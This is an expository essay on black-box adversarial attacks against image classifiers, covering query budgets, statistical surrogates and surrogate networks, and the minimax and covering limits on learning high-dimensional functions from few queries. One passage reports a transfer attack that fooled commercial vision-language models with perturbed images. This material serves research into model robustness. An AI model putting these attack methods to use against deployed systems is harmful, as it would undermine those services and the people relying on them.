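# Learning high-dimensional functions from few queries: surrogate models in black-box adversarial attacks

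## The attacker's problem: an unknown function and a limited number of queries

A black-box adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model err by changing its input very slightly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The attacker can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but cannot inspect the model itself. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which identify what is in a picture, because an attacker can alter a picture without a person noticing.

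The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two images look the same to a human. GoogLeNet, the classifier they attacked, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) similarly altered an image of a stop sign so that a classifier labelled it a yield sign.

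Such a small change can do this because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of M input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of ε × M × the average size of a weight. With M = 100,000 and ε = 0.007, that is 700 times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, the score typically moves by only about twice the size of one weight. In high dimensions, an attacker who guesses the directions therefore achieves almost nothing compared with one who knows them. Goodfellow and his co-authors could compute the directions because they had access to the network (a "white-box" attack), but a black-box attacker has to find them some other way.

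### The attack as a search for a high value

Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise f(x) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image and f is the objective, a number that measures how badly the target model does on the altered image x. The condition prevents any input value from changing by more than ε. The attacker searches within the small region this allows, called the perturbation ball (a cube under this way of measuring distance). In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs, ε is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

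A common choice of f, used in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019), is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the right class. If the target gives the right class a probability of 60% and the most likely wrong class 30%, f is log 0.3 − log 0.6, or about −0.69. Once f rises above zero, the classification is wrong and the attacker can stop. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, and counts an attack as a failure if the queries run out before the sign changes. In both cases, the attacker needs only a point past the threshold, not the maximum of f.

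That describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model must output a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, so query counts for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

### What the target returns

With score-based access, the target returns a probability or other confidence score for every class, so the attacker can evaluate f directly and see whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. With hard-label access, the target returns only the top label. Nearly all small changes leave that label unchanged, so nearly all queries return the same answer. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way around this, which is to replace f with the distance from x₀ to the point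 where the label flips in a given direction. This distance varies gradually with the direction, so the attacker can search for the direction that makes it smallest. Measuring the distance once takes a series of queries, each of which narrows down where the label changes.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier returns less information. The study ran targeted attacks on one classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. When the classifier returned all its probabilities, the median successful attack took 11,550 queries. It took 49,624 when the classifier returned only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it returned only the label. Methods have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains. *Random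 Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while hard-label attacks need thousands.

More informative answers do not guarantee a better attack, though. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for targets that return scores for just the top few classes, as commercial services often do. They adapted a strong score-based attack to this setting, giving it the top label and its score, but a hard-label attack that ignored the score mostly beat the adapted attack.

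### Budgets and how to keep score

The query budget n is the number of inputs that the attacker may send. In most experiments it applies to each image separately, and an attack that has not succeeded after n queries counts as a failure. Ilyas and colleagues justify such limits partly by price. They cite a commercial image filter that charged upwards of 2.40 dollars per thousand queries beyond a free allowance, or some 2,400 dollars per million. A thousand queries would cost only a few dollars, so price can hardly be the reason for budgets that small. Suya and colleagues add that the service may cap the rate of queries and that the attacker may want to avoid suspicion. They also mention a case with no limit, in which the model runs in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware.

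Query budgets have fallen steeply. In 2019, Shukla and colleagues described 10,000 or 100,000 queries as typical and aimed to use fewer than 200. Cheng and colleagues allow 1,000. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), says in its taxonomy of attacks that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

Two numbers usually summarize an attack. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack succeeds within the query budget, counting only images the target originally classified correctly. The average or median query count covers only successful attacks, so it can mislead on its own: an attack that fails on hard images can have a low count because only easy images are included. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of one attack on the ImageNet classifier MobileNet-v2. One had a median of 26 queries and fooled the classifier on 78.7% of images, while the other had a median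 of 54 and fooled it on 98.7%. Neither the success rate nor the query count includes work the attacker does offline, such as training their own network.

### Thousands of inputs, a thousand queries

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 inputs. An ImageNet image at 299 × 299, a common resolution, has 268,203. An attacker who used 1,000 queries to test one input at a time would test about a third of the inputs in the CIFAR-10 image, or less than half a percent of those in the ImageNet image, and would have no queries left to use what they had learned.

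An attacker cannot try every possible query. Papernot and colleagues note that a model with M inputs, each taking one of K values, has K^M possible queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^7,398 queries. Restricting the search to the perturbation ball at ε = 8/255 leaves at most 17 levels per input, but 17^3,072 is still about 10^3,780.

Attacks still succeed with few queries. On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against three classifiers with fewer than 20 queries on average. Their method used a network trained beforehand on the same kind of images, but a comparable method without such a network succeeded more than 99% of the time with 81 to 93 queries. Either the attacker does not need to know most of the function, or the knowledge comes from somewhere other than the queries.

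### Two things called a surrogate

Both of those attacks rely heavily on a stand-in for f, but the researchers use the term "surrogate model" differently. Shukla and colleagues mean a regression model that the attacker fits to the answers received so far. Cheng and colleagues mean a neural network that the attacker can inspect, and they add a footnote to distinguish the two meanings. "Statistical surrogate" is a clearer name for the first and "surrogate network" for the second.

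A statistical surrogate usually starts with no knowledge of images. The common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts f at any point from the values at nearby queried points, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from them. In Bayesian optimisation, the attacker sends the next query where the prediction and its uncertainty together look most promising, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats. The attacker fits a separate model for each image, using no more values than the query budget allows, and discards it afterwards.

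A surrogate network is a classifier that can label any image before the attacker has queried the target. Because the attacker has access to its weights, they can compute how to change each pixel to fool it. Whether the same changes fool the target depends on transfer, the tendency of an input built against one model to work against another. Some attackers train the network on the target's answers, and others use one trained elsewhere. Attackers can also combine the two kinds of surrogate. The attack that needed fewer than 20 queries uses a Gaussian process whose starting guess is a surrogate network's loss, so the queries only have to correct the difference between that guess and the target's loss.

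### What smoothness buys

Fitting a surrogate to query answers means estimating a function f from samples. If the attacker knew that f was a straight line in one variable, two samples would determine it. That would be parametric estimation, where the formula is known except for finitely many numbers. Nonparametric estimation assumes no formula for the true function. *Nonparametric Regression*, lecture notes by Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), explains that the estimate can still have a formula, as long as we don't assume that the true function has the same form.

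Without a formula for the function, some assumption is needed, or a sample would give no information about any other point. The usual assumption is smoothness, which statisticians measure by a number α. In *Lecture 25* of a signal-processing course (Nowak and Hall, 2010), α = 1 means that the function changes by at most L × t between any two points a distance t apart, for some constant L, so its steepness is limited. For α = 2, the change in slope is limited in the same way, so the function cannot bend sharply either. α is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within bounds, and a larger α means a smoother function.

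Suppose we measure a function of one variable between 0 and 1, with L = 1, at eleven points spaced 0.1 apart, and get zero every time. The natural estimate is that the function is zero everywhere. If α = 1, it could still reach 0.05 halfway between two samples. If α = 2, its slope can only change gradually, so it can reach at most 0.00125. Halving the gaps cuts the largest possible error by half when α = 1 and by three quarters when α = 2.

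These figures are worst-case errors, the largest that any function of the stated smoothness could cause, and minimax theory evaluates estimation methods by this measure. For an attacker, the worst case is that the only adversarial examples lie under the bump. The flat function and the function with a bump give the same eleven answers, so no analysis of those answers will reveal the examples. Taking more samples solves this problem with one variable, but with 3,072 variables no feasible number of samples closes the gaps. Prediction nonetheless often works in high dimensions, and Tibshirani and Wasserman's explanation is that the true function presumably has more structure than smoothness alone. If so, the attacker's prospects depend on what that structure is and who already knows it.

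### Three views of what a surrogate can do

One view is that the attacker should do without a surrogate and use every query near the input being attacked. Ilyas and colleagues add small random patterns and their negatives to the current image and use the model's scores to see which ones help the attack. They average the results to estimate the gradient, take a step along it, and repeat.

A second view is that the target's answers are more useful if the attacker builds a model from them. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the labels the target gave to synthetic images, then attacked the substitute. Shukla and colleagues work on a smaller scale, fitting a Gaussian process for each image.

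The third view is that the useful knowledge exists before the first query, in networks that other people have trained for similar tasks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered images so that commercial models that read both pictures and text would mistake them for a different picture they had chosen. They shaped the images using only public networks, without using the commercial models' answers. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 61% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 60% against its GPT-6 Astra.

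The views differ on several questions of fact. If finding one bad input is much easier than learning f, the worst-case theory of estimation is a problem for the second view but hardly affects the first. Much also depends on whether f varies in thousands of independent directions. Shukla and colleagues assumed that it does not. For one classifier, they searched over 972 numbers and enlarged the result to fit an image of 150,528. When an attack with a statistical surrogate succeeds, it is not obvious whether the surrogate fitted f or only kept the search in a good region. The third view requires surrogate networks to resemble their targets closely, even when nobody outside the company has seen the target's training data. All three views take the query budget as given, which assumes that whoever runs the target can enforce it.

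## Why samples cannot cover a high-dimensional space

An attacker who learns the objective f from the target's answers has to predict f for images they have never sent. The natural way to do this is to use the target's answers for similar images. But when images have thousands of input values, almost no image is similar to any of the thousand an attacker might have queried. This difficulty is geometric and doesn't depend on how the target works. Yuan and He (2021), in *Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces*, call high dimensionality the central challenge in black-box attacks.

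### Neighbourhoods that are empty or not local

An image with d input values can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional cube with edges of length 1. If samples are spread uniformly at random over this cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has about 1% of the volume, so its edges have length 0.01^(1/d). That length is 0.01 in one dimension, 0.63 in 10 dimensions, 0.955 in 100, and 0.9985 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. At that size, a neighbourhood with 1% of the samples spans almost the whole range of every input value.

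This undermines the simplest prediction methods. A nearest-neighbour average predicts f at a point by averaging the answers at, say, the 10 closest of 1,000 samples. In high dimensions, even the closest samples are far away. A kernel average instead uses the samples within a neighbourhood of fixed size and gives closer ones more weight. If the neighbourhood spans half the range of each input value, it holds about one of 1,000 samples in 10 dimensions. In 100 dimensions the expected number is 8 × 10^−28, so the neighbourhood almost certainly contains no samples.

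The perturbation ball is a cube centred on the original image x₀. If an attacker sends 1,000 random queries from this cube in 3,072 dimensions, even the query nearest to x₀ will typically change at least one input value by 99.8% of the permitted amount.

### Counting the queries

A cleverer method might learn more from the same samples, so a general limit has to hold for every method. Suppose again that the steepness of f is at most L, the Lipschitz constant, with distance now measured as the largest difference in any single input value (the maximum norm). Let L be 1, and suppose the attacker wants to estimate f to within 0.1 everywhere in the unit cube.

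One evaluation determines f to within 0.1 at every point up to 0.1 away in each coordinate, and those points form a small cube with edge 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each edge of the unit cube, so 5^d of them fill it and 5^d evaluations are enough. The number 5^d is called the covering number, the smallest number of these small cubes that cover the unit cube.

Fewer than 5^d evaluations are not enough, because the small cubes around the samples then have a total volume of less than 1 and leave a gap. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) uses a "fooling function", whose value at each point is the distance to the nearest sample. This function never rises faster than L allows, and it exceeds 0.1 somewhere in the gap. Both the function and its negative are zero at every sample, so the attacker sees the same answers for each, and any estimate must be wrong by more than 0.1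 for at least one of them.

The count, 5^d, is about 9.8 million for d = 10, 8 × 10^69 for d = 100, and 10^2,147 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072.

Even if the attacker only wants the average value of f over the cube, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 still takes roughly 5^d evaluations, according to *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (2012). In high dimensions, most of the cube is far from every sample, so the fooling function is large almost everywhere.

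*The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) notes that choosing each query after seeing the previous answers doesn't help in this worst case either. If every answer is zero, the attacker's strategy produces a fixed sequence of queries, and some fooling function is zero at all of them.

Random queries help the attacker estimate the average of f, provided the attacker accepts an error that is probably small rather than guaranteed to be small. With 1,000 random queries, the typical error is at most about 3% of the typical size of f, whatever the dimension. But the attacker cannot tell from the average where f is high. Krieg and Ullrich report that the number of queries needed to recover f everywhere still grows exponentially with the dimension when the queries are random, even if f is infinitely smooth.

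Consider smooth functions of d variables whose values and derivatives of every order stay between -1 and 1. With fewer than 2^(d/2) samples (for even d), no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error on these functions than guessing zero everywhere. For a CIFAR-10 image, 2^(d/2) is about 10^462. The proof builds functions by adding up 2^(d/2) independent pieces, each with its own coefficient. Requiring the sum to be zero at a sample puts one linear equation on the coefficients. With fewer samples than coefficients, some sum is therefore zero at every sample but not everywhere.

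Smoothness can help in some cases. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of infinitely smooth functions, with a different limit on the derivatives, for which the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially. But they think assumptions about structure, such as f being a sum of functions of a few variables each, are often a better way to make the problem feasible.

### Whether the small perturbation ball helps

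The attacker does not need to know f over the whole unit cube, only within a perturbation ball of radius r, such as 8/255. If they want to know f to within η, each query covers a cube that extends η/L in every direction. The ball extends r in every direction, so by the same volume argument they need at least

(Lr/η)^d

queries. This is the exact number when Lr/η is a whole number. The radius matters only through Lr, the most that f can change between the original image and the edge of the ball. If Lr is no larger than η, one query at x₀ is enough. A nearly flat function is cheap to learn, however many dimensions it has.

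A function that flat has no adversarial examples. At the original image x₀, f is negative, and the classifier's margin is how far f is below zero. Since f can rise by at most Lr within the ball, an adversarial example can exist only if Lr exceeds the margin, which is about 0.69 in the earlier example with probabilities of 60% and 30%. If Lr is smaller than the margin, one query at x₀ is enough to prove that no adversarial example exists. If Lr is larger, learning f to within a tenth of the margin takes more than 10^3,072 queries on a CIFAR-10 image. Even learning f only to within the margin, when Lr is just 10% above the margin, takes at least 1.1^3,072 queries, or about 10^127.

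The 2013 paper on numerical integration reaches a similar conclusion when L limits the change per unit of straight-line distance. The number of samples grows exponentially with d unless L shrinks faster than 1/√d. The diagonal of the unit cube has length √d, so the exception is again a function that barely changes between opposite corners.

These counts assume that f could be any function with the given Lipschitz constant. Steepness alone does not make a function hard to learn. The weighted sum in the earlier example with 100,000 inputs can be very steep in the maximum norm, yet an attacker who knows that a score has this form can determine it with d + 1 queries. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 3,073 queries, which is feasible but about three times a typical budget.

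### When every point is about equally far away

The methods above rely on some samples being closer than others. In high dimensions, the differences between distances become small relative to the distances themselves, an effect called distance concentration. For two random points in the unit cube, each of the d input values adds 1/6 on average to the squared straight-line distance. When d is large, the high and low contributions largely cancel. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on statistical computation, points out that nearly all distances are close to √(d/6), which is about 22.6 for a CIFAR-10 image.

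*Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) shows that, as the dimension grows, the gap between the distances to the nearest and farthest samples tends towards a nonzero constant that depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 random samples in 3,072 dimensions, the nearest to a given point is about 21.9 away and the farthest about 23.4, so the nearest is only 6% closer.

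The effect also occurs when points are not drawn from a cube. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In 300 dimensions, none was below 20 and most were around 25. The paper adds that a little noise is then likely to change which points are nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same pattern for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data once the data was standardized. Real photographs may behave differently because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but an attacker who adds independent random noise to every pixel gets the full effect.

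Distance concentration matters for the Gaussian process, the usual statistical surrogate. A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean, its prediction before seeing any data, and corrects it using the samples. A parameter called the length scale, ℓ, controls how far each correction reaches. In one common formula, the correlation between two points is exp(−distance²/2ℓ²). If ℓ = 1, the correlation with a sample 21.9 away is about 10^−104. Even the nearest of the 1,000 samples has no practical influence, and the model predicts its prior mean almost everywhere.

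Bayesian optimisation then has little information for choosing the next query, because every unexplored point has the same prediction and uncertainty. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) demonstrated this in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* with a Gaussian process fitted to 20 random observations. They ran a standard optimiser from random starting points to find the most promising next query. With short length scales in high dimensions, the optimiser found no slope to climb and did not move, so the next query was one of the random starting points.

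Software normally fits the length scale to the data, but that can fail for the same reason. Papenmeier and his co-authors started the fitting from a common default of about 0.69. On test problems with 888 and 6,392 dimensions, the length scale stayed near that value and the search did no better than random. The fitting worked when they started it from √d/10 instead.

A long length scale lets samples influence distant predictions, but it assumes that f varies slowly. Papenmeier and colleagues note that if f varies quickly, the model needs a short length scale and cannot represent f globally. The attacker then faces the covering problem again, where only functions that change little can be learned from few queries.

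### Is learning in high dimensions always extrapolation?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that interpolation, or predicting between training examples, cannot explain why neural networks work. This challenges the common view that machine-learning models interpolate well but extrapolate badly beyond their training examples. The paper counts a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull is everything between the smallest and largest examples.

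For points spread evenly over a ball in a high dimension d, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, which is about 10^13 for d = 100. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" also reports tests on real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. Each image was either cropped to a central patch or shrunk, and the share of test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as more input values were kept.

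They also looked at the features that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 of the 512 features, chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull. With 20 features the share was 21%, and with 30 it was zero.

A statistical surrogate is an even more extreme case, because the hull of 1,000 queries has at most 999 dimensions. It therefore has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a random new point is certain to fall outside it. The surrogate may still work, since networks classify images outside the hull very well, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that being inside or outside it is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes. The covering count is a more serious problem for the attacker because it limits accuracy directly.

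The main objection is that the test should be whether a model interpolates along the surface on which the data lie, not whether a new point falls inside the convex hull of the samples. François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, suggested this test in 2019, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets it out. Natural images may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and a network can interpolate along that surface even where a straight line between two examples would leave it. For example, a new point on a circle can lie between two old ones along the curve but outside their convex hull. Balestriero and colleagues partly addressed this objection with simulations in which data on a one-dimensional curve still needed exponentially many samples if the curve wound through many dimensions. But that result uses the straight-line definition of interpolation, not Chollet's.

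*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) tested the objection on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer into a few and then reconstructed them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images were inside the training hull. With 16 numbers, only about half were, and an image's distance from the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull.

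*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argued that test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set even in the features a network extracts, and that moving them to the hull would require significantly changing the objects they show. Bonnasse-Gahot does not dispute that they lie outside it in the original features. The disagreement is about which space to measure in, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* says both accounts are probably right.

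The choice of space matters to an attacker because a Gaussian process that compares raw pixels cannot use the compressed space, while a surrogate network has learned features from many images before the attack starts. However, Bonnasse-Gahot studied ordinary test images, not adversarial ones. An adversarial example is very close in pixels to an image that the target classifies correctly, so closeness in pixels does not guarantee a correct prediction.

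Reliable extrapolation is possible under stronger assumptions. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove error guarantees outside the region the training data came from, for functions that become increasingly smooth in their later coordinates. Under that condition, extra dimensions can enlarge the region where extrapolation works. Pixels have no such natural order, so an attacker would first have to find coordinates in which f behaves this way.

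## The minimax rates that limit estimation

The covering count gives only the number of queries needed to reach one chosen accuracy, assuming exact answers and a limit on the function's steepness. Statisticians use minimax rates to describe how fast the error falls as the attacker sends more queries, and whether it falls faster for smoother functions.

### Defining the worst case

Suppose the attacker sends inputs x₁, …, xₙ from the unit cube in d dimensions and receives answers yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ. A method A turns the answers into an estimate of f. Beforehand the attacker knows only that f belongs to some class F, such as the functions with smoothness α whose derivatives stay between −1 and 1. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, define the minimax risk as

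Rₙ = min over x₁, …, xₙ and A of ( max over f in F of the expected value of ‖f − A(y₁, …, yₙ)‖ )

The innermost part is the size of the error, such as its root-mean-square over the cube, averaged over the noise. The maximum is the method's largest such error over all functions in F. The minimum is the smallest worst-case error that any method and any set of query points can achieve. The maximum is needed because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same function makes no error when that function is the true one.

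Statisticians cannot compute Rₙ exactly for most classes, so they look for its rate. The lecture notes *Minimax Lower Bounds* define a sequence sₙ as the optimal rate if no method has a worst-case error below c × sₙ and some method has one below C × sₙ. The constants c and C do not depend on n but may depend on everything else, including the dimension.

### Stone's rates

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, found the rate for estimating f at a single point from noisy samples at random positions. It is

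n^(−α/(2α+d))

The theorem covers several kinds of noise, including yes-or-no answers where f(x) is the probability of a yes. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, then showed that the same rate holds for the root-mean-square error over a whole region. For the maximum error, log n / n replaces 1/n, because noise causes a larger error at the worst point than at a typical one. The logarithm has little effect here, since with α = 2 and n = 1,000 it raises the rate by about 32% in 10 dimensions and 4% in 100.

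The dimension d increases the error much more, because it appears in the exponent. To halve the error, the attacker has to multiply n by 2^((2α+d)/α). The table gives this factor for α = 2, along with figures for exact answers, for which the error decreases at the rate n^(−α/d).

| Inputs d | Noisy answers: rate at n = 1,000 | Noisy answers: data needed to halve the error | Exact answers: rate at n = 1,000 | Exact answers: data needed to halve the error |
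|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 5.7 times | 0.000001 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 0.37 | 128 times | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 100 | 0.88 | 2^52 (about 4.5 × 10^15) times | 0.87 | 2^50 (about 10^15) times |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | 2^1,538 (about 10^463) times | 0.996 | 2^1,536 (about 10^462) times |

The rate is 1 with one sample, so if the constants can be ignored, a rate of 0.88 means that a thousand noisy samples in 100 dimensions reduce the error by about an eighth. For a CIFAR-10 image, they reduce it by less than half a percent.

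More smoothness would help, but α has to grow with the dimension d. If α = d/2, the exponent is 1/4 in every dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, the function would then need bounded derivatives up to order 1,536.

### Bumps that the answers cannot reveal

The lower bound is easiest to see when queries return exact answers. We divide the cube into h^(−d) cells of side h and put one smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. Squeezing a bump to width h multiplies its derivative of order α by 1/h^α, so the bump can only be about h^α high if it is to stay in the class F.

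If there are fewer queries than cells, some cell is empty and its bump acts as a fooling function. The queries can't reveal the bump's sign, so any estimate is wrong by about h^α for at least one of the two signs. Cells with side of order n^(−1/d) can outnumber n queries, so the maximum error is at least of order n^(−α/d). Root-mean-square error falls no faster, because with twice as many cells as queries, at least half the cells are empty and the attacker has to guess the signs of the bumps over at least half the cube. For α = 1, this is the covering argument solved for the error instead of the number of queries.

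When the answers are noisy, one query per cell is not enough. The average of k answers still has noise of about σ/√k, so the attacker needs about (σ/h^α)² queries in a cell to tell which way its bump points. Over all the cells that comes to

h^(−d) × σ² h^(−2α) = σ² h^(−(2α+d))

queries. Setting this equal to n and solving for the height h^α gives (σ²/n)^(α/(2α+d)), which is Stone's rate.

Ignoring constants, a two-dimensional function with α = 2 and h = 0.1 has 100 cells with bumps 0.01 high, and 100 exact answers are enough to determine every sign. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, each sign takes about 100 queries and the whole function takes 10,000. In ten dimensions there are 10^10 cells of the same width, and determining their signs under the same noise takes 10^12 queries.

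The argument works because the signs are independent. A query in one cell gives no information about the bump in any other, so the only way to learn all the signs is to query every cell. A function is easier to learn than the rate implies if its behaviour in one region reveals its behaviour elsewhere.

### Local averaging attains the rate

A lower bound could be too pessimistic, so Stone also needed a method that reaches it. The simplest candidate estimates f(x) by averaging all the answers within a distance h of x. This makes two kinds of error. The function takes slightly different values at the neighbouring points, which causes a bias of up to about h^α. The noise does not average out completely either, and since about n h^d samples lie in the neighbourhood, it leaves a variance of about σ²/(n h^d). The mean squared error is roughly

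h^(2α) + σ²/(n h^d)

A larger neighbourhood increases the bias and reduces the variance. The two terms are equal when h^(2α+d) = σ²/n, and the root-mean-square error is then (σ²/n)^(α/(2α+d)), which matches the lower bound.

A plain average does this for α up to 1. For smoother functions, a plain average can fail to benefit from the extra smoothness, so Stone fitted a polynomial to the answers in the neighbourhood by least squares. For α = 2, the polynomial is a linear function with d + 1 coefficients.

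This method attains the rate only at sample sizes far larger than those in these attacks. With σ = 1, α = 2 and n = 1,000, the best neighbourhood contains about 250 samples in one dimension, seven in 10 dimensions and 1.3 in 100. A linear function in 100 dimensions has 101 coefficients, too many to fit to one or two samples. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,073, more than the attacker's whole query budget.

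### Noise is a minor problem in high dimensions

Most classifiers return the same probabilities whenever they receive the same image, so the exact-answer rate is usually the relevant one for score-based attacks. Stone remarked that his lower bound probably fails when the noise vanishes. For decades, statisticians studied the noisy case while numerical analysts studied the exact one, and the rates for the noisy case did not reduce to those for the exact case as the noise level σ went to zero.

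DeVore and colleagues joined the two. For a family of smoothness classes, and for errors such as the root-mean-square, they proved that the minimax risk is of order

n^(−α/d) + min{1, (σ²/n)^(α/(2α+d))}

The first term comes from the gaps between samples and the second from noise. They are equal when σ is about n^(−α/d), and below that level the noise hardly matters. For α = 2 and n = 1,000, this threshold is one millionth in one dimension and 0.87 in 100 dimensions, where f never exceeds 1. An attacker in high dimensions therefore gains almost nothing from noise-free answers, because the gaps alone make the error about as large as it can be.

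### Estimating gradients

An attacker who fits a surrogate often wants its slope more than its value, because the slope shows how to change the image. Stone's theorems also cover derivatives, and the exponent for a derivative of order m is (α − m)/(2α + d). This is smaller than the exponent for the value because a bump of height h^α and width h has a slope of about h^(α−1), so a bump too small to detect distorts the slope more than the value. For α = 2, halving the error in a first derivative takes 2^14 = 16,384 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 2^104 times as much in 100.

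The attacker doesn't need a separate method to estimate the gradient. *Finite Sample Bounds for Non-Parametric Regression* (Maran and Restelli, 2024) constructs an estimate of f whose derivatives estimate the derivatives of f at the best possible rate. Differentiating a good surrogate is therefore reasonable, though the gradient will be less accurate than the surrogate.

These rates apply to gradients throughout a region. An attacker who wants the gradient at one image can put all the queries next to it. If the answers are exact, changing one input at a time by a tiny amount gives the whole gradient to almost any accuracy with d + 1 queries. For a CIFAR-10 image that is 3,073 queries, far fewer than 10^462. *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions* (Krieg, 2018) uses small clusters of d + 1 points in this way within a proof. Stone's rates therefore limit an attacker who wants a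 model of f across the perturbation ball much more than one who only wants to know which direction increases f fastest from the current image.

### Counting functions instead of building bumps

The bump construction has to be redesigned for every new class of functions. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, showed that for many classes the size of the class is enough to determine the rate. Let N(ε) be the largest number of functions in F that are all more than ε apart from one another. Its logarithm is the metric entropy of the class. If the functions are bounded and the noise is Gaussian with fixed σ, the minimax root-mean-square error is of the order of the ε that solves

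n ε² = log N(ε)

The right-hand side is the information the attacker needs to single out one function among N(ε). The left-hand side is, up to a constant, the information that n answers can supply. When the candidate functions differ by about ε, one noisy answer carries at most about ε²/(2σ²) units of information about which of them is true. *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) states this bound for general classes. If the answers supply too little information, every method often chooses the wrong function, by a result from information theory called Fano's inequality.

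For smooth functions, placing a bump with one of two signs in each of h^(−d) cells gives 2^(h^(−d)) functions. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) uses a standard lemma from coding theory to select a large subset of these sign patterns, any two of which differ in many cells. The selected functions are about ε = h^α apart, so log N(ε) is about ε^(−d/α), and solving the equation gives Stone's rate again. With α = 2 and d = 100, an accuracy of 0.1 corresponds to a metric entropy of about 10^50 and requires about 10^52 samples, ignoring constants.

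The same counting method shows how much it would help to know the formula for f except for k coefficients. The number of functions near the true one, which is all that Prasadan and Neykov count, grows like a constant to the power k, however small ε is. Its logarithm is proportional to k, so the mean squared error is about k/n. More dimensions then mean more coefficients and proportionally more data, but the exponent of n stays the same.

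This argument needs noise, because a single exact number can in principle carry unlimited information. With exact answers, the proofs count unknown coefficients instead.

### Infinitely smooth functions

A larger α improves the rate, and for functions with infinitely many bounded derivatives, the worst-case error in any fixed dimension eventually falls faster than n^(−r) for every r. But the attacker may need a very large number of samples before this happens. *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) shows that the worst-case error does not fall at all with fewer than 2^(d/2) samples, the bound mentioned earlier, which is about 10^462 for a CIFAR-10 image.

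Their theorem also holds when the attacker can take any linear measurement of f, such as its average over a region or its derivative at a point, and can choose each one after seeing the earlier results. It therefore covers a white-box attacker who receives the value and full gradient of f at every query, which amounts to 3,073 linear measurements each time. Gradients make attacks much easier, but this attacker would still need more than 10^458 queries to learn the worst function in this class.

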